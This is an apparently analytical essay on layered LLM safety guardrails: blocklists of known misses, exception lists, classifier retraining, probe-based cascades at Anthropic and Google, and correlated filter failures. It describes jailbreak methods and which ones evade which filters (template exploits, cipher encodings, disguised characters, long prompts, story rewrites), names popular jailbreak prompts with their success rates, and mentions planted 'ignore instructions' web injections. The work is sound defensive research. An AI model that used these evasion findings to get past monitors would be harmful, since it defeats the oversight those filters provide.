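These results also do not rule out filters that detect harm from the model's internal states, as *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) tries to do.

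### Where the assumptions nearly hold

Set membership works much better when the rule is a list. Suppose an operator wants to stop a model from printing any of 50,000 leaked passwords. The list is complete, every entry is off limits no matter who asks, and printing any other string doesn't break the rule. Amer and colleagues confirm that a simple program can enforce a finite list of banned phrases without error, reading the text only once. An initial filter is also safe here, because everything it releases is allowed.

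Hashes of known harmful files and lists of confirmed malicious web addresses come close to this ideal. But changing one byte of a file changes its hash, and address lists lag behind new sites, as Chrome's local list did. Even the password rule covers only exact strings, so a user may be able to get the same information by asking the model to write it in another form.

A fixed list can also work for the actions of an AI agent, a model that uses tools or runs programs. Rice's theorem implies that no filter can always predict from a program's text whether the program will take a forbidden action. But Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions exactly if it can check and stop each action before it happens. This doesn't help when the action is ordinary and the harm is in the content, such as a file with dangerous instructions.

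The lists that best fit the theory often gain little from a learned filter. Random passwords and file hashes have no pattern for a classifier to learn, so a plain Bloom filter or an exact lookup is the better choice. Malicious web addresses do have patterns, so a small classifier saved memory in Kraska and colleagues' phishing test. But the patterns can also help a classifier recognise malicious addresses that nobody has listed yet, and an operator who wants to block those addresses can't count them as false positives.

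## What can a backup list of known misses still do?

A backup list blocks harmful prompts that the classifier is known to miss. The guardrail blocks a request if the classifier flags it or the list contains it. The list corresponds to the backup filter in Mitzenmacher's sandwich, but this guardrail has no initial filter, so the classifier still examines every novel attack.

As with the backup filter, an operator builds the list by running its whole archive of known harmful prompts through the classifier and listing those that score below the threshold. No archived prompt can then get through in the same wording. The guarantee covers only exact matches, and the classifier may well miss a reworded version for the same reason it missed the original.

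### What a shorter list saves

Suppose the archive holds a million prompts and the classifier misses 5% of them. The backup list then has 50,000 entries instead of a million. A 5% miss rate is realistic for a recent guardrail. *DARWIN* (2026), which continually trains a guardrail against a program that invents new attacks, reports an average recall of 95.0% on nine benchmarks.

Cutting the list from a million entries to 50,000 saves a trivial amount of memory. With a 256-bit hash for each entry, the list shrinks from 32 MB to 1.6 MB. If the operator stores shorter hashes, the smaller list also produces fewer accidental matches. With 40-bit hashes and 10 million requests a day, a million entries would produce about nine accidental matches a day, and 50,000 would produce about one every two days.

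The saving in review time matters more. At one minute per prompt, checking the backup list's 50,000 entries takes about 830 hours, compared with 16,700 for the whole archive of a million prompts. Checking is also most useful on the backup list because mislabeled prompts are concentrated there. If 1,000 of the archived prompts are really harmless, a good classifier will pass nearly all of them, and the operator will record them as misses. They make up 0.1% of the archive but about 2% of the backup list, and each one on the list blocks innocent users until somebody removes it.

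### A new classifier needs a new list

A backup list fits one classifier at one threshold. Suppose the operator switches to a better classifier, which misses 40,000 archived prompts instead of 50,000:

| | New classifier catches | New classifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier caught (not on the old list) | 940,000 | 10,000 |
| Old classifier missed (on the old list) | 20,000 | 30,000 |

The old list still covers 30,000 of the new classifier's misses. The other 10,000 aren't on it because the old classifier caught them. If the operator keeps the old list, those 10,000 prompts will get through, even though the new classifier is better overall.

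Machine-learning researchers call such cases negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all samples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, which is 1% here. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that a new model can make fewer errors than the old one on the same test and still fail on samples the old one got right. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses the term "security regression" for malware that a detector caught before an update and misses after it.

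Retraining a classifier on all the old data doesn't fully prevent it from missing prompts it used to catch. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail at the security company Sangfor that went through six rounds of retraining, each starting from the same base model and keeping all the examples from earlier rounds. The first round taught it to recognise harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese. On a test set reproduced from a published attack of this kind, the six versions had F1 scores (out of 100) of 94.0, 91.7, 97.3, 94.6, 93.1 and 94.0. Sangfor's release rule allows a new version to lose up to five points on any earlier threat. An overall score doesn't show which prompts have started getting through, so the operator has to rescore the archive to find them.

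Rescoring archived prompts is cheap. A million prompts of 3,000 characters each would cost $450 at Amazon's price of $0.15 per 1,000 text units. If the operator has stored each prompt's score, it can update the backup list after a threshold change without rescoring. For example, if the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the operator adds every archived prompt that scored between the two.

This problem is more likely to affect an operator who forgets to rescore, or who kept only hashes, which no classifier can score. An operator who rents a classifier may not know that the provider has changed it. Scores can also shift without an update if the classifier reads the whole conversation, because the text before a prompt varies. An operator could add a safety margin by also listing prompts that the classifier only just catches. To find them, the operator could adapt a test that Ming and colleagues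 use to choose training data. They run each example through the guardrail eight times and count it as hard if the model gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less.

A simpler option is to list the entire archive. With the current classifier, the full list blocks exactly the same requests as the backup list, because the classifier already flags all 950,000 extra prompts. The full list takes 32 MB and keeps working when the classifier changes, but a harmless prompt in the archive stays blocked even after a better classifier would have let it through. For exact matching, then, the list of misses is most useful for deciding which entries people should check and which deserve a wider match.

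### How much recall the list adds

The list adds recall only when someone sends a harmful request that exactly repeats a listed miss. If *r* is the share of harmful requests that repeat an archived prompt, and *u* is the share of those repeats that the classifier misses, then

added recall = *r* × *u*.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and 200 of them repeat an archived prompt. If the classifier misses 5% of the repeats, the list stops ten more requests a day and adds one percentage point of recall. The share of repeats that the classifier misses, *u*, could be much higher than the 5% miss rate in the archive if users mostly copy prompts that get past the classifier, because the archive rate counts each prompt only once. With *u* at 50%, the list would stop 100 requests a day.

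How much the list helps also depends on when the operator finds the prompt, and the first use always gets through. If people send a prompt 1,000 times and the operator finds it after the 50th, the list stops 950 uses. If nobody sends the prompt again after the first use, the list stops none.

Once the list is running, the operator can easily measure how many extra requests it stops by counting those that match an entry but that the classifier would have passed. Calculating recall from this count is harder because it requires an estimate of all harmful traffic, including attacks nobody has noticed.

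### How often harmful prompts repeat

Published figures for *r* are scarce and come from public research chatbots. I know of no published figure for *u* from a working guardrail.

The highest figure comes from *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026), a study of systems that choose which AI model should answer a request. Chen split the opening messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, into two batches. In the second batch, 61% of the messages that OpenAI's moderation tool had labelled as harassment repeated a message from the first batch.

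For that figure, Chen counted messages as repeats if they had the same length and the same scores from two models, so a few may be different texts. The batches are groups of files and may not be in chronological order. The data also has no user identifiers, so a few people or scripts could have sent most of the copies.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offers more direct evidence about jailbreaks. The researchers gave the public free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to record the conversations, and found that many jailbreaks were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The table shows the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts. A use counted as successful if either of two toxicity detectors flagged the chatbot's answer.

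| Jailbreak | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

Seven entries would have covered 9,845 uses, which is a lot for a few minutes' work. But the detectors flagged about 276,000 user messages across the collection, so these jailbreaks account for less than 4% of the harmful traffic by that measure. The table also gives little support to the idea that people mainly copy what works, since Do Anything Now had the most users and the lowest success rate.

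Scripts can inflate repetition in public logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyzed a later and larger version of WildChat, found large spikes in traffic after September 2024. The spikes coincided with a surge of templated conversations, apparently from automated use, and removing those conversations cut the spikes by more than half.

Ordinary prompts repeat less than Chen's harassment messages. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 197,217 single-message conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models. Removing duplicates within each month cut the prompts by 20% on average, but only 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Repetition also depends on the subject. In *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025), a system that reuses stored answers when a new question is similar enough to an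 old one could do so for 55% of code-generation requests, 12% of general chat and 6% of medical questions.

*r* could therefore plausibly range from a few per cent to more than half, depending on the service and the type of harm. An operator should measure it on its own traffic by hashing each harmful request it finds and counting how many it has seen before.

### Five ways to respond to a new miss

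When staff find a harmful prompt that got through, they can add its exact text to the list or use wider matching that also catches rewordings. Wider matching usually takes longer to prepare and risks blocking more harmless prompts.

| Response | Time to take effect | Rewordings covered | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact entry | Minutes | None | Only people who send that exact text for a harmless reason |
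| Normalised text | Minutes | Look-alike letters, hidden characters and other changes that the normaliser can undo | Almost as few as with an exact entry |
| Pattern | Minutes to write, longer to test | Changes that the author anticipated | Harmless text that quotes or happens to fit the pattern |
| Nearest neighbour | Minutes to hours | Many close paraphrases, fewer new disguises | Harmless prompts that resemble a harmful one |
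| Retrained classifier | Less than a day to several weeks | The widest range, including some unseen variants | May rise or fall across all traffic |

Patterns suit jailbreaks because many jailbreaks consist of a fixed text with a slot for any harmful request. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls the fixed text the exploit and the request the payload. If a user copies the exploit and adds a new payload, no whole-prompt entry will match the new prompt, but a pattern can still match the exploit.

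Piet and colleagues also found a way to extract the exploit automatically. When a model gives a harmful answer, a small language model separates the prompt into the exploit and the harmful request, which it does correctly 95% of the time. The system then combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the exploit is general enough to be worth writing a pattern for. This method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. That false positive rate would be too high for automatic blocking, but the method could suggest patterns for staff to check.

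Instructions planted in web pages to mislead AI agents are even more repetitive. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources for 3,963 suspicious phrases and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. Of these, 95% came from 54 templates. The most common template told the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, with the quantity varying between pages. The search could find only instructions that contained one of these phrases, so it probably overstates how repetitive planted instructions are.

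The same search shows how patterns can block harmless text. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 43% of the 27,860 matches in the main web collection as planted instructions. Harmless matches included tutorials and news articles about such attacks. But there was only about one unconfirmed match for every 76,000 addresses. At that rate, a blocklist screening 10 million requests a day would wrongly block about 130 of them.

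An operator can check a pattern on past traffic before using it. If it matches none of 300,000 randomly chosen harmless requests, its true rate of wrongful matches is very likely below one in 100,000. (With no matches in *n* trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*.)

**Nearest-neighbour matching** blocks a new prompt if its embedding is close enough to that of a prompt on the backup list. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. On Chatbot Arena this added little to exact matching, as counting prompts with a similarity above 0.95 as repeats raised the month-to-month repeat rate only from 7.3% to 9%. A looser limit would find more rewordings but also make more mistakes. *MeanCache* (2024) tested two systems for reusing stored answers and found that one wrongly matched 233 queries and the other 89.

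A safer design lets a classifier make the final decision. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that searches a library for the two unsafe and two safe examples most similar to a prompt, then gives all four to a classifier along with the prompt. Staff can update the library in minutes to hours, while retraining the classifier takes days to weeks.

On one unfamiliar dataset, adding examples to the library raised the system's area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, from 0.229 to 0.791 without retraining. The new examples came from the same collections as the test prompts, so the result shows how well the system learns a known type of content and is weaker evidence about new disguises. The library also helped when the test replaced letters with similar characters. The system scored 0.805 on that test, compared with 0.697 for a similar classifier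 without a library.

### From a few examples to a retrained classifier

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these methods directly. Each defence received a few successful examples of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy for the defences to learn from. The tests used new attacks of the same kind and unseen variants. For example, a defence that had learned from requests in a Caesar cipher faced requests in Morse code.

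With one example per strategy, a retrained classifier cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. Patterns written by a language model cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold but lost much more of their effect on the variants, as did a simple classifier based on embeddings. All the methods somewhat increased refusals of ordinary prompts, and the retrained classifier increased them least.

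When the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set, which included generated attacks. Adding only the new miss to the training data is therefore much less effective than also adding generated variations of it.

The models in that experiment are now old, but later production systems have built on the idea. Piet and colleagues studied gradual change in jailbreaks, using jailbreaks and ordinary prompts from ten months of 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. Piet and colleagues expect it to fail against a completely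 new technique, because the classifier would label those attacks as harmless and then be retrained on those wrong labels.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) instead updates a guardrail when it detects prompts unlike its training data. Ming and colleagues found that two new kinds of misinformation looked like ordinary text, so the detector never flagged them and the guardrail never learned to block them.

In Sangfor's system, people must confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then generate and check about 4,000 training examples, and the guardrail retrains. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the company's manual method. Over two months in 2026, it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models couldn't write good training data.

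An exact entry or a tested pattern can block known misses during the hours before the new classifier is ready. But the backup list is a poor training set by itself. When Ming and colleagues trained only on examples that the current model got wrong or found difficult, the new model caught 89.9% of requests for help with gambling and wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless requests. Adding some of the easy examples raised the first figure to 98.9% and lowered the second to 1.5%.

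Some systems now update themselves without human involvement. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers at regular intervals, such as weekly or monthly, and adds what it finds to its knowledge bases. But public collections can be unreliable. When Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 prompts from one collection of jailbreaks, only 938 were reusable jailbreaks. Many of the others were explicit role-play stories, but some were harmless or borderline, and importing those automatically could lead to wrongful blocks.

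### When to remove an entry

Exact entries take so little memory that an operator rarely needs to delete old ones. In Piet and colleagues' data, different jailbreaks dominate at different times, but an old one may still be online for someone to copy. An operator has more reason to delete old patterns and nearest-neighbour entries, because they can block harmless requests even when nobody is using the attack.

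An operator can review these wider entries after each retraining. If the new classifier catches the archived prompts that a pattern was meant to cover, the operator can set the pattern to record matches without blocking them. If the pattern then matches nothing harmful that the classifier missed, the operator can delete it. The original prompts should stay in the archive for testing the next classifier.

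Entries can also become wrong when a policy changes. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) considers changes to which groups a hate speech policy protects. Its classifier looks up the current policy for each decision, so a new policy takes effect at once. A blocklist entry keeps the old verdict until someone removes it, so staff should record the reason for each entry and review the affected entries when the policy changes.

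### Exceptions for repeated wrongful blocks

Like the backup list, an exception list corrects known classifier errors. It holds harmless prompts that the classifier wrongly flags, and the guardrail lets exact matches through. In the earlier example of 10 million requests a day, 4,100 of the refusals were mistakes. If 7% of those repeated an earlier mistake, a complete exception list would prevent about 290 a day.

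Exceptions need stricter matching than blocks. If an exception applies to any prompt that contains a certain phrase, an attacker can add the phrase to a harmful request and avoid the classifier. Even an exception that matches only a whole prompt can be risky, because "Please continue" is harmless alone but may follow a dangerous question. An exception should therefore override only the check on that prompt, and the guardrail should still check the conversation and the answer.

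People may also report correct blocks as mistakes to get an exception. Ming and colleagues require human confirmation before each retraining, partly because this makes the system harder to poison, and the same precaution makes sense here.

The safe examples in Meta's library work as weaker exceptions. They give the classifier evidence that a similar prompt was harmless, but it can still flag the new one. Unlike exact exceptions, they cover rewordings, but they don't guarantee that the listed prompt will get through.

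Neither approach is enough when a classifier misjudges a whole style of writing. Sangfor's original guardrail wrongly flagged 67% of the harmless prompts in a role-play test. Nobody could list every harmless role-play prompt, but retraining cut the rate to 1.7%.

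## What have layered guardrails shown in practice?

In published tests, layering has worked best when a learned filter that uses little compute selects what a more compute-intensive one examines. The one system that ran fixed text patterns before its classifiers became less accurate on familiar attacks, and its patterns caught almost none of the unfamiliar ones.

### Patterns in front of two classifiers

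GuardChain, built by Majhi and colleagues, has three stages. The first is a set of regular expressions that match typical jailbreak wording and fragments of system commands. The second is LightGBM, a classifier that combines many small decision trees and runs on an ordinary processor. LightGBM makes the final decision on most prompts, but passes those that score between 0.35 and 0.65 to the third stage, the Mamba-130M model, which runs on a graphics processor.

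Majhi and colleagues used three test sets:

- **Familiar:** 5,924 prompts drawn at random from all nine sources, 3,168 of them malicious.
- **Disguised:** the same prompts with some letters replaced by digits or symbols, some words misspelled and invisible characters added.
- **Unfamiliar:** 3,196 malicious and 100 benign prompts from five sources held back from training.

The table shows how each classifier performed alone. The costs are estimates, calculated by multiplying the hourly price of a rented machine by the time it takes to process one prompt. A busy service could process many prompts together, which would make the models that run on graphics processors cheaper.

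| Classifier | Cost per million requests | Delay | F1, familiar | F1, unfamiliar | F1, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | $0.17 | 3.4 ms | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 |
| LightGBM | $2.77 | 49.4 ms | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 |
| Mamba-130M | $6.80 | 24.3 ms | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | $7.68 | 27.5 ms | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Gemma-2 | $13.54 | 48.5 ms | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 |

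On the familiar set, the patterns settled 1,051 prompts (18%), and F1 fell from 0.968 to 0.909. About 2% of prompts reached Mamba, and adding it raised F1 only to 0.911.

LightGBM alone wrongly blocked 68 harmless prompts and missed 131 attacks, a total of 199 mistakes. With the patterns added, an F1 of 0.909 implies roughly 600 mistakes if the number of attacks caught stayed about the same. If the 400 extra mistakes were all harmless prompts that matched a pattern, nearly four in ten of the patterns' decisions were wrong, and the false positive rate rose from 2.5% to about 17%.

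Majhi and colleagues don't report how many harmless prompts the patterns blocked, so the extra mistakes may have other causes. A change of threshold could explain at most about a quarter of them. LightGBM used a threshold of 0.33 when it worked alone, but a different threshold affects only prompts with middling scores. Only 110 prompts scored between 0.35 and 0.65, and the estimate of a quarter assumes the pipeline misjudged all of them.

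Two other results also point to the patterns as the most likely cause, though only counting the prompts they wrongly blocked could confirm it. Majhi and colleagues got an F1 of 0.971 on familiar prompts when they paired LightGBM with Mamba and left out the patterns. On the disguised set, where the patterns decided only about 4.5% of prompts, F1 fell only slightly, from 0.948 to 0.942.

The patterns probably account for only part of the drop in delay. Mean delay on the familiar set fell from 49 to 32 milliseconds, which Majhi and colleagues attribute to the prompts that skipped LightGBM. But only 18% of prompts skipped it, which should cut the mean only to about 41 milliseconds unless those prompts were unusually slow to process. On the disguised set, the delay fell by 42% although the patterns settled only 4.5% of prompts. Much of the drop must therefore come from something else, such as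 how the team timed the two systems.

### Attacks that never reached the stronger classifier

On the unfamiliar set, the full pipeline let most attacks through:

| Filters in use | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Benign prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 1 | 3,195 | 0 |
| Patterns and LightGBM | 889 | 2,307 | 3 |
| Patterns, LightGBM and Mamba | 1,286 | 1,910 | 7 |
| Mamba alone | about 3,116 | about 80 | 42 |

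LightGBM caused most of the failures. It scores prompts by their words and letter sequences, and it gave many unfamiliar attacks such low scores that they never reached Mamba. Majhi and colleagues say this happened to 2,307 attacks, or 72%. That figure is too high, because Mamba caught 397 of those attacks and so must have received them. At most 1,910 attacks, or 60%, could have failed to reach Mamba.

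Majhi and colleagues sent more prompts to Mamba by widening the band of uncertain scores from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65. This raised F1 on unfamiliar attacks from 0.478 to 0.573 and changed F1 on the other two sets by at most 0.002. But an attack that scores close to zero would still fall outside any moderate band. To find such mistakes, an operator would have to send the stronger classifier a sample of the prompts that the weaker one confidently passed.

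The right escalation band also depends on the task. For toxic comments, LightGBM's best threshold was 0.15, far from the middle of the band, and the standard setting escalated 99.5% of comments.

Mamba alone was faster than the pipeline on unfamiliar attacks (24 milliseconds compared with 43), but it cost more. Majhi and colleagues estimate that the pipeline costs $3.58 per million requests, about half the cost of Mamba alone, but they counted only one classifier per prompt. Every prompt runs through the first classifier, at $2.77 per million, and the 20.3% that are escalated also run through Mamba, at $6.80 per million, so the pipeline costs about $4.15 per million requests. Mamba alone costs about 1.6 times as much and catches 2.4 times as many attacks.

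LightGBM accounts for two-thirds of the $4.15. A support vector machine would cost a sixteenth as much as LightGBM and score almost the same on familiar prompts.

Mamba's F1 of 0.981 on unfamiliar attacks is misleadingly high because 97% of the test set was malicious. A filter that blocked every prompt would have scored 0.985. Mamba wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 benign prompts, while that filter would have flagged all of them.

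Mamba may also have been trained on attacks like these. Majhi and colleagues used one trained version of Mamba for all three test sets, and they don't show that its training left out the five held-back sources. Gemma-2's F1 on these attacks rose from 0.795 to 0.997 when its training included prompts from all nine sources, and LightGBM scored 0.991 in a test where it had apparently trained on them too. Mamba's apparent ability to generalise could therefore come partly or entirely from training on similar prompts.

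The disguised test has a similar problem. LightGBM scored 0.948 in the main results but only 0.346 in a later test of the same kind, probably because only the first version was trained on disguised prompts.

### Anthropic's four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compared four generations of Anthropic's guardrail against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse:

1. The last-generation system has one classifier for the prompt and a separate one for the answer.
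2. The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt.
3. The two-stage cascade puts a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one.
4. The production system uses a probe as its first stage. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes anyway as it processes text.

Paid testers attacked each system. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Compute is relative to the last-generation system.

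| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

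The 0.073% refusal rate is for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the last-generation design. The 0.38% rate given earlier is for the version Anthropic originally published.

Cost fell a great deal, but the evidence for better protection is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the production system were only as secure as the last-generation one, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, they would still have a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The production system also refuses more traffic than the two-stage cascade, which at 10 million requests a day would mean 5,000 refusals instead of 3,600.

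No tester found an attack on the production system that answered all eight questions in that much detail. Nobody found one on the two-stage cascade during the paid testing either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that software faults can let attacks through however good the classifiers are, so operators need to test the whole system and not just its parts.

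An attack that gets past the guardrails can still make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions using two attack methods that scattered a request across a longer text and disguised the answer. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one method and to 49% with the other. The gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

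### Where the savings came from

The two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier, so adding a first stage reduced compute by less than a further factor of two.

Because that first stage had to examine everything, it used 77% of the cascade's compute, as calculated earlier. The team therefore needed a first stage that used much less compute.

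A probe takes almost no compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B model would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

When the first stage of a cascade is nearly free, the total cost is roughly the escalation rate times the cost of running the second stage on all traffic. The production system's probe escalated 5.5% of traffic. By the paper's figures, running the second stage on all traffic would cost between 50 and 64 on the table's scale. 5.5% of that is 2.8 to 3.5, which is most or all of the production system's cost.

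### Why a probe adds more than a second classifier

The probe also makes the second stage more accurate. When the probe escalates an exchange, the production system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

Cunningham and colleagues tested such combinations on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with every filter set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the small first-stage classifier from the two-stage cascade and almost as few as the larger second-stage one. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's stopped many more attacks than either did alone. Averaging the two classifiers' scores helped only modestly and took more compute.

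Averaging two filters' scores helps catch an attack that one filter misses only if the other gives it a high score. The two classifiers' scores tended to rise and fall together, so they often missed the same attacks. The probe's scores were less correlated with theirs, even though it was trained on similar data. This is likely because the classifiers process only the text, while the probe uses the protected model's internal activations. If that model has correctly interpreted a disguised request, its activations may reflect the meaning even when a smaller classifier misclassifies the same text.

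The test slightly overstates how well the combinations work, because Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights using the same attacks they tested on. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the pair that combined the probe with the larger classifier. The probe also flagged a larger share of harmless scientific requests. An operator who rents a model usually has no access to its activations, so the probe is mainly an option for the companies that run the models.

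*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a single probe that works as a cascade. It starts with a weighted sum of the activations and stops if the result is clear. Otherwise, it adds terms that multiply activations together, which can capture more complicated patterns. On a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, this performed about as well as using every term on every prompt, while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the weighted sum alone.

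### First stages at Google and OpenAI

Google also uses probes to protect Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks. In the paper's cascade, the probe allows prompts with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, can't block anything without the classifier.

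The combination had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone while sending less than 10% of prompts to Flash. The weighting counts a wrongful flag on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. At one setting, the combination achieved this at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty was too large to rank most of the settings reliably.

Kramár and colleagues' results for separate kinds of prompt are more informative than the average:

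| Filter | Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Earlier attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the result when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless words. The probe Google selected uses the score of the most suspicious short stretch of text. Google trained it only on short prompts, but it still worked on long ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave similar accuracy but took 22 times as much compute.

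An operator who tested only on short prompts would have had little warning that the two older designs would fail on long ones. The selected probe also missed twice as many of the stories as Flash did. If it gives most of these attacks low scores, the cascade will release them without sending them to Flash, much as GuardChain released unfamiliar attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the filter.

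OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 first use a fast classifier to decide whether content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning monitor judges whether it is dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues quote this description from the model's 2025 system card, a safety report published by OpenAI. OpenAI activated its biological and chemical safeguards for gpt-5-thinking as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

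A subject is usually easier to recognise than an intention, so a small topic classifier can have high recall. The compute needed for the second stage depends on how common the subject is. If 2% of a general chatbot's traffic concerns biology, the second stage runs on about 2% of requests. A coding assistant that used "software" as its topic would escalate nearly everything and save almost no compute. A topic classifier can also miss a request whose subject is disguised.

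OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes classifiers that read a written policy each time they make a judgment, so staff can change the policy without retraining. OpenAI recommends them where speed matters less than well-explained decisions. This makes them useful as a slow second stage in a cascade, where only escalated requests have to wait.

OpenAI's more recent experience shows why it needs filters outside the model. In its system card for GPT-6.2, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company says it adjusted when the two new models refuse high-risk requests after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. The model's own refusals are also a layer, and an update can weaken them just as it can make a classifier miss attacks it used to catch.

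### Layers that miss the same attacks

Two filters that miss 10% and 20% of attacks would together miss only 2% if their mistakes were independent, but real pairs of filters miss more.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) screened 15 defences for how much each one worsened answers to ordinary requests. They then tested the better ones, alone and in combination, against five attacks chosen from a pool of 19. Each attack had between 5 and 80 attempts at every harmful request and counted as successful if any attempt worked. PromptGuard, a classifier with 86 million parameters, cut the attacks' success by 54.0% on average, and WildGuard, with seven billion, cut it by 79.9%. If their misses were independent, the two together would have cut it by about 90.8%. The measured cut was 86.7%, which left 13.3% of successes instead of 9.2%.

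Adding more filters of the same kind brought diminishing gains. Among classifiers that check the model's answer, the best pair cut attack success by 83.7%, the best three by 86.7% and all four by 87.6%.

Luo and Han recommend three combinations, which they chose using older models and then tested on GPT-5.4-mini with mostly new harmful requests. The last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the guardrail refused.

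| Combination | Total parameters | Added delay | Attack success removed, older models | Attack success removed, GPT-5.4-mini | Harmless prompts refused, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers on the prompt | 7.1 billion | None | 86.7% | 90.4% | 1.2% |
| Two on the prompt, two on the answer | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s | 94.6% | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| Two on the prompt, a safety reminder, three on the answer | 43.1 billion | 2.16 s | 97.4% | 100% | 7.6% |

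On GPT-5.4-mini, the second combination is nearly five times the size of the first and refuses almost seven times as many harmless prompts, but it lowers the attack success rate by only two more percentage points. An operator with a tight limit on wrongful blocks might reasonably prefer the smaller one. The attacks were all single prompts that Luo and Han selected for their success against undefended models. Attacks designed to beat a particular combination would probably succeed more often.

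GuardChain's support vector machine and Mamba classifiers also made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Majhi and colleagues report that only 23% of the two classifiers' errors on familiar prompts overlapped, and conclude that they fail on different inputs. But each was wrong on only about 4% of the 5,924 prompts, so if their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about nine. Both were actually wrong on between about 50 and 90, depending on how the paper calculates the 23%. The two still complement each other, but an operator who multiplied their miss rates would badly overestimate the protection.

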